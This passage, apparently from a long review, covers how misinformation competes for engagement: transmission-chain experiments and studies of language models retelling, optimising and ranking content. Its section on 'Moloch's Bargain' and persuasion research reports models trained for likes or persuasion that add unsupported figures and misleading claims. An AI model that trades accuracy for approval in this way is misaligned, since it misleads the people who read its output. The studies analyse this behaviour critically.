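Stewart and colleagues also tested the idea on real publishers. They took the 25 most recent stories from each of 20 misinformation sites and 20 mainstream ones, and had 1,000 Americans rate how accurate the headlines seemed. On Facebook, stories that seemed less accurate drew more engagement at the misinformation sites (average correlation −0.11 in the paper's preprint), while stories that seemed more accurate drew more at the mainstream sites (correlation 0.13). Yet in surveys of 511 people from the general population and 119 Twitter users who had shared links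 to misinformation sites, both groups were more willing to click on and share headlines they thought were accurate.

The surveys are good evidence that people want to be seen to value accuracy, and perhaps that they do value it, but weaker evidence of what people do on Facebook, where nobody asks them to rate anything. The correlations are small and come from a single snapshot of each site, so they cannot show whether publishers react to their readers. Tracking each site over time would be a better test. If the model is right, a site that wants to spread falsehoods should become less accurate after its engagement rises and more accurate after its engagement falls.

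Even so, the argument weakens the common inference that people prefer the posts they react to most. Mosleh and colleagues' figure of 7% for the lowest-quality links comes from comparing posts by the same account, which does not remove differences in timing. If some accounts post poor links when their followers are most active, part of the 7% may be due to timing rather than followers' preferences.

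Stewart and colleagues also considered publishers who want only engagement, as many makers of synthetic content do. Publishers who start with no assumptions about what readers want, and try every strategy, end up getting more engagement for true stories than for false ones. Those who start by assuming that readers like falsehoods publish more of them whenever engagement rises. Their false stories then get more engagement, which seems to confirm the assumption even if it was wrong.

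Tutorials could spread such an assumption. The influencer who told his viewers that stranger AI pictures get more engagement may have been right, but viewers who make only strange pictures will not find out whether ordinary ones would have done as well.

### Where the predictions differ

The three models give different answers about what would happen if conditions changed:

| Model | Making content gets cheaper | Likes and shares count for less | Audiences pay more attention to quality |
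|---|---|---|---|
| Chujyo and colleagues | Low-effort share rises if attention is fixed | No ranking in the model | High effort can survive |
| Germano and colleagues | No change, because the supply of items is fixed | Clicks move towards the truth on divisive subjects, and away from it on others | Nobody in the model judges accuracy |
| Stewart and colleagues | No change, because output is one story per round | No ranking weights in the model | Readers engage more with true stories |

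Only the effort model lets the amount of content grow, so it is the most relevant to generative AI, though it is also the furthest from deception. Its prediction depends mostly on how the search cost, c_A, changes as content multiplies. If the cost is fixed, a flood of low-effort items goes unwatched, but if it grows with the number of inspections, the same flood can end selective viewing. Chujyo and colleagues do not estimate this cost from data, and it probably differs greatly between choosing a recipe and trying to verify a video from a war.

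Germano and colleagues' central assumption has the most evidence behind it, at least for American political news. It implies that the same engagement score can favour accurate claims on one subject and false claims on another, so a platform-wide average could hide both effects.

Stewart and colleagues' result assumes that publishers adjust their mix of true and false stories in response to engagement, and that readers do not notice. There is good evidence that makers of synthetic content track engagement, as the YouTube channels that moved from one war to another appear to have done. But those channels changed their subject, and there is much less evidence that makers adjust how much of their output is true.

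## Which kinds of content survive when people pass them on?

Models of competing content rely on assumptions about what readers like. Psychologists have tried to measure these preferences with transmission chain experiments, in which each participant retells what the previous one produced, as in the game of telephone. Frederic Bartlett developed the method in the early twentieth century to study memory, and found that people reshape stories to fit what they expect. Researchers on cultural evolution now use it to look for content biases by checking which parts of a story remain at the end of the chain.

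### How a chain works

In one of the stories in Acerbi (2022), *From Storytelling to Facebook*, an infectious disease breaks out in a fictional US hospital, causing 500 cases in the largest outbreak for 25 years. One version gives the likely source as contaminated faeces in the hospital's toilets, while the other mentions only that the disease can spread by touch. The first participant reads one version and then, on a new screen, rewrites it as if telling a friend. The second participant reads only this retelling and writes another for the third.

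Coders then check each text for nine pieces of information, such as the name of the disease and the number of cases. A text that keeps six of them scores 67%. Because the two versions differ in only one detail, a consistent gap between their scores suggests that the detail made the whole story easier to remember.

A chain like this has no selection between stories, because every text, however dull, produces exactly one retelling. Fitness does not vary, so any change in the average story belongs in the Price equation's transmission term. Details compete within the story, and each one either reaches the next version or disappears. Chains therefore measure how content changes as people retell it, which a platform's data on reach do not capture.

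In everyday life, people also choose what to read and what to repeat. Stubbersfield organises his review around three steps that Eriksson and Coultas distinguished in 2014: choosing to receive something, remembering it, and choosing to pass it on. The standard chain tests only remembering. It also leaves out conversation, so participants cannot ask each other questions or show boredom.

Lyons and Kashima found that stories drifted towards common stereotypes when participants were told to communicate them to someone, but not when they were told only to recall the text.

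### Bad news

In *The sky is falling*, Bebbington, MacLeod and colleagues (2017) had people pass a story along 92 chains of four people each. The story contained clearly good events, clearly bad events, and ambiguous ones. The bad events survived better than the good ones, and the ambiguous events became more negative as the story moved down the chain. The shift in the ambiguous events matters more for deception because it changes what the story claims. But a story that has lost its good events can also mislead, even if everything left in it is accurate.

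The researchers also used videos to make participants more or less anxious, but this did not change how much negative material they passed on. In Cognition and Culture's *The sky is falling* (2017), an online discussion of the experiment, Thomas Müller pointed out that the story had no neutral events, so good events might also have an advantage over neutral ones, though a smaller one than bad events have. Piers Kelly wondered whether people would have done the same with a story they thought was true, since fiction needs trouble to have a plot.

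People may favour bad news partly because they believe it more readily. Fessler, Pisor and Navarrete (2014), in *Negatively-Biased Credulity and the Cultural Evolution of Beliefs*, compare this to a smoke detector, which is set to go off too often because a false alarm does much less harm than a missed fire. They argue that ignoring a true warning has usually been worse for people than heeding a false one, but that with tips about opportunities, neither mistake has been consistently worse.

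To test this, they worded each of ten facts as either a hazard or a benefit. On a seven-point scale of how true the statements seemed, 202 American volunteers rated the hazard versions 4.74 on average and the benefit versions 4.34. A repeat with 977 people gave averages of 4.59 and 4.16. The gap is modest, but knowledge of the subject can't easily explain it, because both versions describe the same fact.

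Fessler and colleagues then had seven coders read 220 popular urban legends. The coders reported a hazard in 78% of their ratings and a benefit in 24%. This is weaker evidence of a bias in what people pass on, because the sample contains only legends that succeeded. People might invent three times as many legends about hazards as about benefits, which could produce the same ratio even if both kinds spread equally well. Ruling this out would require a sample of legends that failed, and those are hard to collect.

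### Dreaded risks, and what happens when people see the original again

Warnings can also become more alarming as people pass them on. *The amplification of risk in experimental diffusion chains* (Moussaïd, Brighton and Gaissmaier, 2015) found that messages about a risk gradually lost their content while people's sense of danger grew. *Bad News Has Wings* (Jagiello and Hills, 2018) tested whether this depends on how much people dread the subject. The study had 154 participants in seven chains about nuclear energy and seven about food additives. The first person in each chain read four articles, about 1,500 words in total, that gave a balanced account of benefits and dangers, and then wrote a message for the next person.

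Over the whole experiment, 74% of the statements about nuclear energy were negative, compared with 65% of those about food additives. The negative share rose along the nuclear chains and showed no clear trend along the food additive chains, but the difference between the two trends was not statistically significant. The evidence that messages about nuclear energy were more negative is therefore stronger than the evidence that they became negative faster.

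After the fifth person, each chain split in two. In one branch, the sixth person saw only the fifth person's message, while in the other, the sixth person also saw the four original articles. Having the articles reduced the rate at which people distorted statements from 61% to 20% and led them to add much more new material. But people can quote an article accurately and still choose only its alarming sentences, and the messages from those who had the articles were not significantly less negative. On nuclear energy, they were still more negative than the first person's.

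With seven chains per topic, Jagiello and Hills could easily have missed a moderate improvement in tone. Still, the large fall in distortion suggests that access to the source improves accuracy more than balance. Participants who already knew more about the subject changed their view of the risk less and, across both topics, passed on a smaller share of negative statements.

News stories seem to change in a similar way. Penn Today reports research by Shiri Melumad and others in which the further news moved from its source, the more people retelling it selected facts, offered their own interpretations and leaned towards the negative.

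### Gossip and ghosts

Social information, meaning information about people's relationships and dealings with each other, also survives well. Stubbersfield describes chains in which participants kept more of it, and kept it more accurately, than comparable non-social information. Stubbersfield, Tehrani and Flynn found that in urban legends, too, social information survived retelling better than information about threats to survival. But people did not prefer the social legends when choosing which to read or pass on, so the advantage seems to have come from memory.

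Counterintuitive ideas, such as a ghost that walks through a wall, break a basic assumption about what kind of thing something is. A man who eats only blue food is odd but breaks no such assumption. People in France, Nepal and Gabon all remembered counterintuitive ideas better than ordinary ones. The advantage is greatest when a few such ideas appear among mostly ordinary material. Researchers disagree about whether the best number in a folktale is one to two or two to three, and some experiments suggest that these ideas improve memory only when they make the story more coherent.

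Content may matter more than who is speaking. Berl and colleagues played participants stories in regional accents of high or low prestige, and found that social, threatening, negative and some counterintuitive content influenced what survived more than the accent did. If this holds online, an unknown account that posts such content is at less of a disadvantage than one might expect. But an accent is a weak sign of authority, and a famous name could well count for more.

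### When good news does better

In two sets of chains, one with 40 participants and the other with 36, more of a story survived when people rated it as more morally good, while ratings of moral badness did not predict survival. The stories came in versions that differed in whether someone had acted deliberately. In one story, a cyclist's flat tyre is caused either by a thorn or by a stranger with a knife. Participants' skin responses in the second set gave no sign that physically arousing stories had an advantage.

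These experiments were small, and even they do not support a simple preference for positive stories. In the first set, stories that featured anger or disgust survived better than stories that featured gratitude. "Negative" also covers too many different things to be a single trait. For example, a story about a thief and a story about a rescue may both begin with a disaster.

What people pass on also depends on the audience. Stubbersfield cites a 2021 study by Fay and colleagues in which people favoured negative content when the receiver was absent, but not when the receiver was present. People may avoid giving bad news in person because they want to make a good impression. Van Leeuwen and colleagues found that people preferred to pass positive stories to strangers and negative ones to friends. The audience for a public post is absent and mostly strangers, so the first finding suggests that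 people would favour negative content there, while the second suggests they would favour positive content.

### Retelling and sharing

People can share a post without remembering it or even understanding it. Acerbi tested how much this matters using the same three stories in two experiments with British participants. Each story had a version with the supposedly attractive detail (negative, threatening or disgusting) and a neutral version.

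The first experiment used standard chains, with 1,080 people in total. Each story went through 120 chains of three people, and half of those chains began with the attractive version. In the second experiment, 1,200 other people read the original stories and said whether they would share them. Half imagined posting anonymously on a large network such as Reddit, and half imagined sharing with friends on their favourite platform. The table gives the estimated advantage of the attractive version. A negative number means the neutral version did better.

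| Type of detail | Retelling | Sharing anonymously | Sharing with friends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 0.126 | 0.644 | 0.607 |
| Threat | 0.098 | 0.231 (not significant) | 0.165 (not significant) |
| Disgust | 0.040 (not significant) | −0.370 | −0.061 (not significant) |

The retelling column uses a different outcome from the other two, so its numbers can't be compared with theirs. The sharing figures are differences in log odds. A value of 0.644 multiplies the odds of sharing by 1.9, so if 20% of people would share the neutral story, about 32% would share the negative one, or 1.6 times as many. This is far more than the 7% difference in engagement between links to the worst and best news sites, but the two figures measure different things. Acerbi changed one detail in one story and asked people whether they intended to share it, while links from a real site vary in many ways at once.

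Only negative content had an advantage in both experiments. Acerbi tentatively suggests that content biases are stronger in retelling than in sharing because retelling also depends on memory. Online sharing might then be less biased towards attractive content than word of mouth is. He thinks this could help explain why false news reaches relatively few people even though much of it is attractive.

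The evidence for this suggestion is fairly weak because it rests on counting significant results, two out of three in retelling and two out of six in sharing. The estimate for threats in anonymous sharing was positive but imprecise. Its p-value of 0.213 implies a 95% confidence interval from about −0.13 to 0.60, so threats could have no advantage, or one nearly as large as that of negative content.

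The retelling results also depend on what the coders count. When Acerbi counted only the details that differed between versions, instead of the whole story, disgust gained an advantage and threat no longer had one. Negative content kept its advantage, but participants' ratings differed more between the two versions of the story used to test it than between the versions of the other stories.

Blaine and Boyer got a different result for threats. In their chains, as Stubbersfield describes them, participants selected items to pass on without having to remember them, and they chose threats more often than positive, neutral or other negative items. Blaine and Boyer's participants chose among several items, whereas Acerbi's decided about one story at a time. Choosing among several is perhaps closer to a feed, where posts compete for limited attention.

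Sharing is also only one of the reactions that a recommender counts. Acerbi notes that the news people read most generally differs from the news they share most. A story about a threat that people stop to read but would be embarrassed to pass on could do badly in his second experiment and still do well on a platform that rewards viewing time. Small advantages in sharing may also grow on a feed, because it shows successful posts to more people, whereas his participants saw each version equally often.

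### Changing a story on purpose

Stubbersfield, Tehrani and Flynn (2018), in *Faking the News*, cite an analysis of Facebook status updates that people copied from each other, in which 11% of copies contained a change. If each copy has an independent 11% chance of a change, about half the texts will still be exact after six successive copies. Many of the changes people make are probably deliberate, so Stubbersfield and colleagues designed a chain to study deliberate change on its own.

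Participants edited four BBC news stories, with the text in front of them, to make each one so interesting that a reader would probably repeat it to someone they knew. They could change whatever they liked but had to change at least two things. Each edited story went to the next person, who edited it again. Ten chains of three students produced 40 final stories. Eleven people had rated the originals on seven-point scales, and another hundred rated the results.

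| Story | Plausibility before | Plausibility after | Emotion before | Emotion after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree planting on a Cumbrian hill | 6.00 | 2.77 | 3.73 | 4.18 |
| Delays on a Scottish bridge | 4.91 | 2.89 | 3.36 | 4.21 |
| Pea plant growing in a man's lung | 2.82 | 1.94 | 5.55 | 4.76 |
| Tiger in a Harlem apartment | 3.82 | 2.20 | 5.36 | 4.54 |

Plausibility fell significantly in every story except the one about the pea plant, which was the least plausible to begin with. Emotion changed significantly only in the tiger story, where it fell. Social information increased in the bridge story. Jokes appeared in 57.5% of the final stories, while exaggerations and impossible things such as unicorns each appeared in 52.5%. In one version, the growth in the man's lung went from half an inch long to three miles. Other participants added celebrities such as Charlie Sheen.

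This design is the closest of these to a maker chasing engagement, but it lacks the selection that makers depend on, because every edited story went to the next person whether or not anyone liked it. Stubbersfield and colleagues suggest that in real life readers would pass on only the most successful versions. People who tried to make stories more interesting made them much less believable and no more moving, which gives some idea of how much that selection would have to correct. Raters did not judge how interesting the stories were, so the edits may still have made them more interesting.

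The chain produced many falsehoods but probably little deception, because few people would mistake a three-mile pea plant for news. If a maker publishes a hundred such edits and copies the one that gets the most reactions, the same instruction to be interesting could lead to deceptive stories or obvious fantasy, depending on whether viewers react more to believable stories or to jokes.

*What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026) describes a more recent design, in which a story passes along a chain of planning, writing, reviewing and revising. A person or an AI system handles each stage and is told to be as creative as possible. The same design could test deceptive content if participants were told to get the most likes from readers and someone checked the claims at each stage.

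### True and false messages written by people and AI

Fay, Ransom and colleagues (2025), in *Truth over falsehood*, compared true and false messages directly in four experiments with 4,607 participants in total. Unlike in chain experiments, nobody retold the messages. Two experiments used messages written to persuade, and two used messages written to attract as much attention as possible. In each pair, people wrote the messages for one experiment and the language model GPT-3.5 wrote them for the other (Setionago, 2026, *New research suggests truth has a natural competitive edge over misinformation*). Some messages had to draw on information the writer believed to be true, some on information the writer believed to be false, and some had no such restriction.

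Readers found the messages meant to be true more persuasive and were more willing to share them. False messages often made people believe the claim less. Writers who were free to choose mostly stayed close to the truth. They strayed a little further when seeking attention, but this did not make readers more willing to share their messages. GPT-3.5's messages scored higher than people's on both persuasion and sharing, particularly when the model was told to be truthful.

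Setionago writes that falsehoods may succeed online more because of how platforms are designed than because of what people prefer. But low-quality or false news also did well on Mastodon and early Twitter, where ranking did little or nothing to promote it. The difference in results may instead come from which falsehoods were studied. Those that Fay and colleagues tested were written to order, while the rumours on Twitter had already attracted enough attention for fact-checkers to investigate them. The average falsehood can do worse than the average truth even if the most successful falsehoods do very well.

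The experiments also found that persuasion depended mainly on whether a message seemed true. A convincing fake seems true, so it should be about as persuasive as a true message. Willingness to share depended mostly on positive emotion and on whether the message encouraged social contact, and a false message can have both qualities. The advantage of true messages in these experiments is therefore probably greatest over falsehoods that readers can recognise and smallest over convincing fakes.

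Bravard and Charroin (2025), in *Experimental Insights into Rumor Spread*, registered a plan for an experiment closer to everyday rumour. Some participants will have a reason to manipulate messages, while others will earn money by judging credibility and passing on what is true. Comparing networks where manipulation is possible with networks where it isn't should show whether the honest participants can filter out false rumours.

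Retelling can also remove the information people need to judge a claim. In *The Transmission of Reliable and Unreliable Information* (Graeber, Noy and Roth, 2025), participants heard short economic forecasts and were paid to pass them on faithfully in their own recordings. They tended to leave out how reliable the forecast was. As a result, reliable and unreliable forecasts had similar effects on the people who heard the retellings. Participants left reliability out because it came to mind less often, not because they judged it irrelevant or hard to explain.

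An exact repost keeps a warning that is part of the post, but a new upload or a description to a friend can lose it. Some of the people who reposted a synthetic explosion without its AI disclosure may have wanted to deceive, while others may not have thought to mention it. *Lost Before Translation* (2026) found that signs of uncertainty also erode when language models retell content, though in much longer chains.

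## What happens when language models retell, optimise or rank content?

People did the retelling in most of those experiments. Language models now do much of that work, as well as jobs that people in a retelling chain don't do. A maker can ask a model to rewrite a post, train a model on reactions to earlier posts, or publish on a service where a model chooses what to show. Retelling contributes to the Price equation's transmission term, while ranking selects among finished posts. Training on reactions does both, because the audience's reactions favour some posts and the model then writes more like those posts.

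### Retelling

In 2023 Alberto Acerbi and Joseph Stubbersfield gave an early version of ChatGPT material from human transmission chains and found that it favoured much the same content as people do. According to *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study*, many human biases towards negative, social and stereotype-consistent information also appear when language models summarise the same stories. This is probably because models learn from text that people wrote.

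Newer and much longer chains produced different results. For *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara passed texts through 100 successive calls to Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each call received only the previous message and an instruction to share its important parts with the next AI agent. A final call rewrote the message for a human reader. The researchers ran 100 such chains for each text.

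One text was an invented 195-word news story about a city renovating its libraries, with 26 tracked details. On average 8.8 details, or 34%, remained after 100 steps, and most of the loss came in the first 20. The city's name survived in every chain. Half the hedges, such as a budget being "likely to increase", had gone after a single step, and quotations disappeared almost as fast. The story also shrank to about 50 words, so the remaining text had slightly more tracked details per word than the original. The model was in effect summarising a summary a hundred times, which would shorten any text, so the shortening is less revealing than which details it cut. It kept the place and the money, and dropped much of the information about who had said what and how sure they were.

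Losing hedges did not always make a text sound more certain. Ghafouri and Ferrara wrote ten versions of a passage about artificial sweeteners and weight, from very tentative to absurdly confident. On a 0-to-10 assertiveness scale, the versions started between 2.4 and 7.2, and all ended near 4.4. A false claim that begins as an "irrefutable fact" would end up sounding measured, which could make it easier to believe.

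About 200 people per study then read either an original text or a version that had been through the chain, and rated it from 1 to 7:

| Text | Credible | Genuine | Would like | Would share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedged health text | 3.78 → 4.42 | not asked | not asked | 3.19 → 4.20 |
| Assertive health text | 3.42 → 4.31 | not asked | not asked | 3.10 → 3.65 |
| Calm personal post | not asked | 5.25 → 3.72 | 4.03 → 2.99 | 2.20 → 2.80 |
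| Intense personal post | not asked | 6.02 → 4.74 | 4.40 → 3.27 | 2.54 → 2.53 |

Readers found the retold health texts more credible, though part of the gain may come from removing an odd style, since the originals were deliberately written to sound too timid or too sure. Readers of the retold library story answered 42% of factual questions correctly, compared with 81% for readers of the original. The retold personal posts scored about a point lower on the question about liking. A maker who had a model retell emotional posts this way would probably lose reach on a feed that counts likes.

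The model also changed which emotions came through. The researchers wrote five posts about the same change of job, each dominated by one emotion, and had another model classify the results. After 100 retellings, 96% of the anxious posts still read as anxious, 94% of the angry ones as angry and 89% of the joyful ones as joyful. Only 4% of the disgusted posts still read as disgusted, while 61% had become hopeful. This may be partly because the writer leaves a job, finds another and moves to Seattle, which sounds fairly hopeful without the moral outrage. Changing the audience to a human reader in the final rewrite affected anxiety and anger more than the 100 retellings had. The share of posts that kept their original emotion fell from 96% to 27% for anxiety and from 94% to 59% for anger.

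Ghafouri and Ferrara's results conflict less with Acerbi and Stubbersfield's 2023 finding than they first appear to. The 2023 study looked at which material survives, while much of the later study measured tone, and a model can keep a death in a story but drop the grief. When one text contained four competing arguments about a controversial campus speaker, the retold version kept 29% of the content about the risk of violence and 15% of the content about the university's reputation. Readers of the retold version also rated safety as more important than readers of the original did. This looks rather like the human preference for threats, although the free speech argument survived nearly as well as the one about violence.

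Chain length explains some of the remaining difference. Acerbi describes three steps as standard in human chains. *Language learning, language use and the evolution of linguistic variation* explains that weak biases can have large effects because they accumulate at every step. If a model drops 1% of one kind of detail and 2% of another at each step, 97% of the first and 94% of the second survive three steps, but only 37% and 13% survive a hundred.

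But length can't be the whole explanation, because some of the largest changes came early. Only 16% of the disgusted posts still read as disgusted after ten steps. The models were also built about three years apart, and the texts and instructions differed. I suspect the instructions matter a good deal, given how much the final instruction changed the emotional posts. Someone farming engagement would ask for something people will share rather than for the important parts, and might then train the model on whatever people did share.

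### Optimising

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained models to win an audience's approval and then checked whether their writing had become less honest. In the social media task, a model read a news article and wrote two posts about it. It was told to aim for the most likes "while staying faithful to the facts". GPT-4o mini then played twenty simulated users, each with a different character description, and chose the post each user would like. The researchers kept only the post that most users preferred, along with the reasoning the model had written before it.

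They repeated this for 1,024 articles and then adjusted the model to make the winning posts more probable, by minimising

L(θ) = −E[log π_θ(m | a)]

where a is an article, m is the winning post with its reasoning, and π_θ(m | a) is the probability that the model, with settings θ, gives to that text. This method is called rejection fine-tuning. A second method, text feedback, also trained the model to predict what each simulated user had thought of the two posts. The trained and untrained models then wrote posts about 1,024 new articles.

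This selection is mild because there was only one round, and the better of two variants is on average just 0.56 standard deviations above the mean, by the earlier best-of-many calculation.

El and Zou trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. They used GPT-4o to check each new post for encouragement of unsafe behaviour and for figures that were missing from the article, which they count as disinformation. In the table, a model's lead is its share of votes in head-to-head comparisons with the same model before training, minus 50%, in percentage points.

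| Model and training | Lead | Disinformation | Unsafe encouragement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, untrained | – | 1.66% | 1.60% |
| Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | 5.44 | 3.97% | 1.69% |
| Qwen, text feedback | 7.51 | 4.79% | 1.86% |
| Llama, untrained | – | 7.78% | 0.98% |
| Llama, rejection fine-tuning | 2.82 | 6.64% | 1.24% |
| Llama, text feedback | 2.43 | 5.53% | 1.37% |

The paper's abstract reports a 188.6% increase in disinformation on social media. This figure is for Qwen with text feedback, where the number of posts containing disinformation rose from about 17 to 49 out of 1,024. The abstract doesn't mention that Llama's count fell from about 80 to 57 with the same method.

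El and Zou repeated the experiment with simulated users described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. Qwen's disinformation rate fell from 2.70% to 2.38% with rejection fine-tuning but rose to 4.79% with text feedback. Llama's fell from 5.86% to 4.39% with rejection fine-tuning and to 5.66% with text feedback. Across both audiences, disinformation rose in three of eight comparisons and fell in five, with an average increase of about 0.3 percentage points.

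Some of these changes are probably due to chance. An audience's choices can't affect a model that hasn't been trained on them, yet untrained Qwen scored 1.66% in one set of posts and 2.70% in the other, and untrained Llama scored 7.78% and 5.86%. Qwen's increases with text feedback, 3.1 and 2.1 points, are larger than the 1.04-point gap between its untrained scores, so they are probably real. Llama's largest fall, 2.25 points, is only slightly larger than its gap of 1.92 points.

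Text feedback left both models with similar rates, between 4.8% and 5.7%, although they started far apart. Perhaps both models learned a style of post that GPT-4o mini favours, and that style happens to include an unsupported figure about one time in twenty. Two models are too few to tell, but if this is right, the same audience can make one model less accurate and another more accurate, depending on where each began.

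The measure of disinformation is also narrow. In one example, a trained model gave the death toll of a bombing as 80 when the article had 78, a clear error. But the check would also flag a correct figure that came from the model's training data, and it would miss a false claim without a number. Human reviewers found an added figure in one of ten posts that the check had passed. If that rate held for all the posts, the check would have missed more cases than it caught.

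*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) provides the best evidence that training for persuasion harms accuracy. It tested 19 language models on political issues in experiments with about 77,000 participants. Specialised training and prompting made the models more persuasive, mostly by getting them to include more information. Where these methods increased persuasion, they also tended to make the models' claims less accurate, possibly because the models ran short of true facts to add.

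Fay and colleagues, by contrast, found true messages more persuasive than false ones. Both results can be true, since a long conversation may persuade through the number of its claims even when some are wrong. Neither study used a feed, where a post has to get a reaction within seconds and usually makes only one or two claims.

### Ranking

Chatbots that answer questions from web pages must choose which pages to use, and website owners have started rewriting their pages to be chosen. In *CHASE*, Gao, Su and colleagues (2026) simulated what happens when many owners do this repeatedly. They used 20 queries in each of six domains, including retail, news and debate, with five to ten documents per query.

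In each of 20 rounds, a Gemini model ranked the documents for every query. A simple statistical model then compared the top 10% with the rest on 25 features, including length, readability and the density of statistics, and picked the five that best separated the two groups. A GPT model, instructed to preserve the facts, rewrote about 29% of the losing documents, chosen at random, to bring those five features closer to the winners' average. The winners stayed unchanged. At intervals, a Claude model scored each document for accuracy, completeness and usefulness.

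Gao and colleagues tested whether documents that resembled the winners were also good, using a rank correlation that is 1 if documents more like the winners are always better and 0 if there is no relationship. As a control, they ran the same process in three domains with randomly chosen rewriting targets.

| Domain | Targets from winners | Random targets |
|---|---|---|
| Retail | 0.110 → 0.063 | 0.096 → 0.097 |
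| Debate | 0.104 → 0.039 | 0.009 → 0.023 |
| News | 0.164 → 0.060 | 0.221 → 0.185 |

When the targets came from the winners, the correlation fell in all six domains, by between 0.018 for books and 0.107 for general web pages. The random-target control suggests that rewriting alone does not explain the drop, although the comparison is weak for debate, where the control's correlation was almost zero at the start.

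Quality hardly changed in several domains and rose in retail, with no steady fall overall, but its link to the features the ranker favoured weakened. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people aim for it. Statistics in a document, for example, may be a sign of careful work while only careful writers include them, but they are a much poorer sign once everyone's software adds them. The correlations were weak from the start, so the favoured features were never a good guide to quality. Still, a correlation that is harmless when makers begin to optimise may not stay harmless. The decline therefore matters for any calculation that treats the correlation between accuracy and success as fixed, as the earlier example of keeping the best of many variants did.

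The simulation also shows how small copying errors can accumulate. An audit of 3,472 rewrites found invented material in 3.4% of them, despite the instruction to preserve facts. A document that never reaches the top goes through about six rewrites in 20 rounds. If each rewrite has an independent 3.4% chance of adding an invention and later rewrites keep it, about 18% of such documents will contain one by the end.

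A language model can also choose posts for a social media feed. Bluesky has launched Attie, a tool that uses Claude to build a feed from a user's description of what they want. X's ranker does not use written instructions of this kind.

In *Polarization by Default*, Pagan, Barrie and colleagues (2026) asked three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, to pick the best ten posts from sets of 100 real posts from X, Bluesky and Reddit, using six different instructions. The chosen posts were more polarised than the rest under nearly every instruction. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average polarisation score rose by 0.157 when the models had to pick engaging posts, by 0.149 when they had to pick informative ones, and by 0.208 when they were simply told to rank the posts. The models' tendency to pick news posts may explain part of this, since news posts are presumably more polarised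 than posts about daily life. Toxicity depended much more on the instruction. The models accepted or preferred toxic posts when picking engaging ones, and avoided them when picking informative ones.

A follow-up study, *LLM Recommenders Produce Demographic Inequality Through Content Preferences* (Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues, 2026), used 10,000 posts on X by 1,000 survey respondents. Working from the text alone, the models consistently chose longer, more negative and more opinionated posts. Under the plain ranking instruction, the share of posts about news and social issues was 27.6 percentage points higher among the chosen posts than among the others. But these preferences left most of the choices unexplained. Topic accounted for 4.4% of the variation in which posts the models chose, length for 2.9% and sentiment for 1.4%.

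When the researchers also showed the models how many likes and reposts each post had, the average chosen post had 7.8 likes, up from 2.8. A language model given such counts will therefore pass on some of the audience's existing preferences, whatever style of writing it would otherwise select. Neither study checked whether the chosen posts were true.

Models seem to make texts calmer when they retell them, but to favour negative and opinionated texts when they choose among several. If a maker uses a model to rewrite posts and a platform uses one to rank them, the rewriting would make the posts somewhat calmer and the ranking would favour those that stayed most negative and opinionated. The result would depend on which effect was stronger, as in Nettle's simulation of singers who preferred complicated songs but simplified whatever they heard.

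### Did the audience choose it, or did the generator?

Suppose nine out of ten viral AI images have the same glossy finish. Viewers may like the finish, or the image generator may give it to nearly everything it makes.

Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem in *Mind Viruses*, while studying ideas that spread between AI agents. They had a language model write and revise messages over many rounds, keeping the ones that spread best, and noticed six recurring themes. To check whether these themes helped messages spread, they had the same model write new messages without any selection. Five of the six themes were about as common in the unselected messages as in the successful ones, differing by less than ten percentage points. The sixth appeared in 50% of the unselected messages but only 14% of the successful ones, so selection may have worked against it.

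The themes therefore came largely from the model that wrote the messages, but removing them made the messages spread somewhat less on average. So a trait can help content spread even when it is common mainly because the generator produces it often.

A collection of viral synthetic posts can't show what the audience selected because, like the collection of popular urban legends, it leaves out the failures. If 90% of a generator's images are glossy and 92% of its viral images are, selection has added only two percentage points. Makers rarely publish their discarded drafts, but a researcher can often give the same generator similar prompts to see what it produces before anyone has reacted.

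Long chains of retellings without selection offer another baseline. *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* explains that the forms left after many retellings reflect the biases of whoever did the retelling. If a model's retellings drift towards a certain style when nobody is choosing among them, the audience can't have caused the drift.

El and Zou's experiment lacks a random-selection control. They compared trained models with untrained ones, but training a model on its own posts could change how often it adds figures even if the audience had no preference. Training another copy on posts picked at random would show how much of the change came from the simulated users. The random targets in the *CHASE* simulation serve a similar purpose.

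A strong generator bias can also leave little variation for selection to act on. The hundred retellings of the sweetener text removed 98.5% of the variance in assertiveness between its versions, so a feed that rewarded confident writing would have had almost no basis for ranking one result above another. If many makers use the same few generators with similar prompts, their posts may be similar in tone and polish and compete mainly on what still varies, such as the subject or the claim.

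### How far can simulated audiences stand in for people?

El and Zou tested their simulated audience against real people once, and only for sales pitches. They showed 38 people pairs of product descriptions, one by the untrained Llama model and one by the version trained with text feedback. People preferred the trained model's description in 520 of 925 choices (56.2%), very close to its 55.9% win rate with the simulated customers. The choices came from only 38 people and 49 products, so the estimate is less precise than if each choice had come from a different person.

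This is decent evidence that a model can learn from simulated customers how to write pitches that real people prefer. Sales is also the task in which training most consistently made the models less honest, with misleading product claims becoming more common in all eight comparisons, though by less than half a percentage point in six. But the test with real people did not check whether they preferred the misleading pitches in particular, and El and Zou ran no such test for social media posts.

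The simulated social media users had to read two posts carefully and like one of them, whereas real users can scroll past both. The two character descriptions that El and Zou print as examples come from films, and one is of Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. More seriously, GPT-4o mini played all twenty characters, so they have the same blind spots and probably much the same taste. Twenty real people would know different things, and one of them may know that the death toll was 78. El and Zou acknowledge that real users could recognise and punish fabrications, which might reduce the harm.

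Some other evidence is encouraging. El and Zou cite a 2024 manuscript by Luke Hewitt and others, in which GPT-4's predictions for 476 effects in survey experiments correlated at 0.85 with the actual results. *Bias Cascade* (Zheng, Yao and colleagues, 2026) reports much less encouraging results. It uses a test built from 30 classic experiments on human behaviour to compare what models know about social situations with how they behave when they play the participants. The models could judge the situations accurately and still fail to reproduce the original effects. They did worse when there were more causal steps between the situation and the outcome.

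These results are compatible if survey experiments involve few steps. Often a person just reads something and answers a question, and liking one of two posts is similarly simple. Selection on a feed takes many more steps, from someone first noticing a post to makers copying it and audiences learning to distrust it. Simulated users are therefore most useful for finding wording that might work, which researchers can then test on people, and much less reliable for predicting what a feed will contain after thirty rounds.

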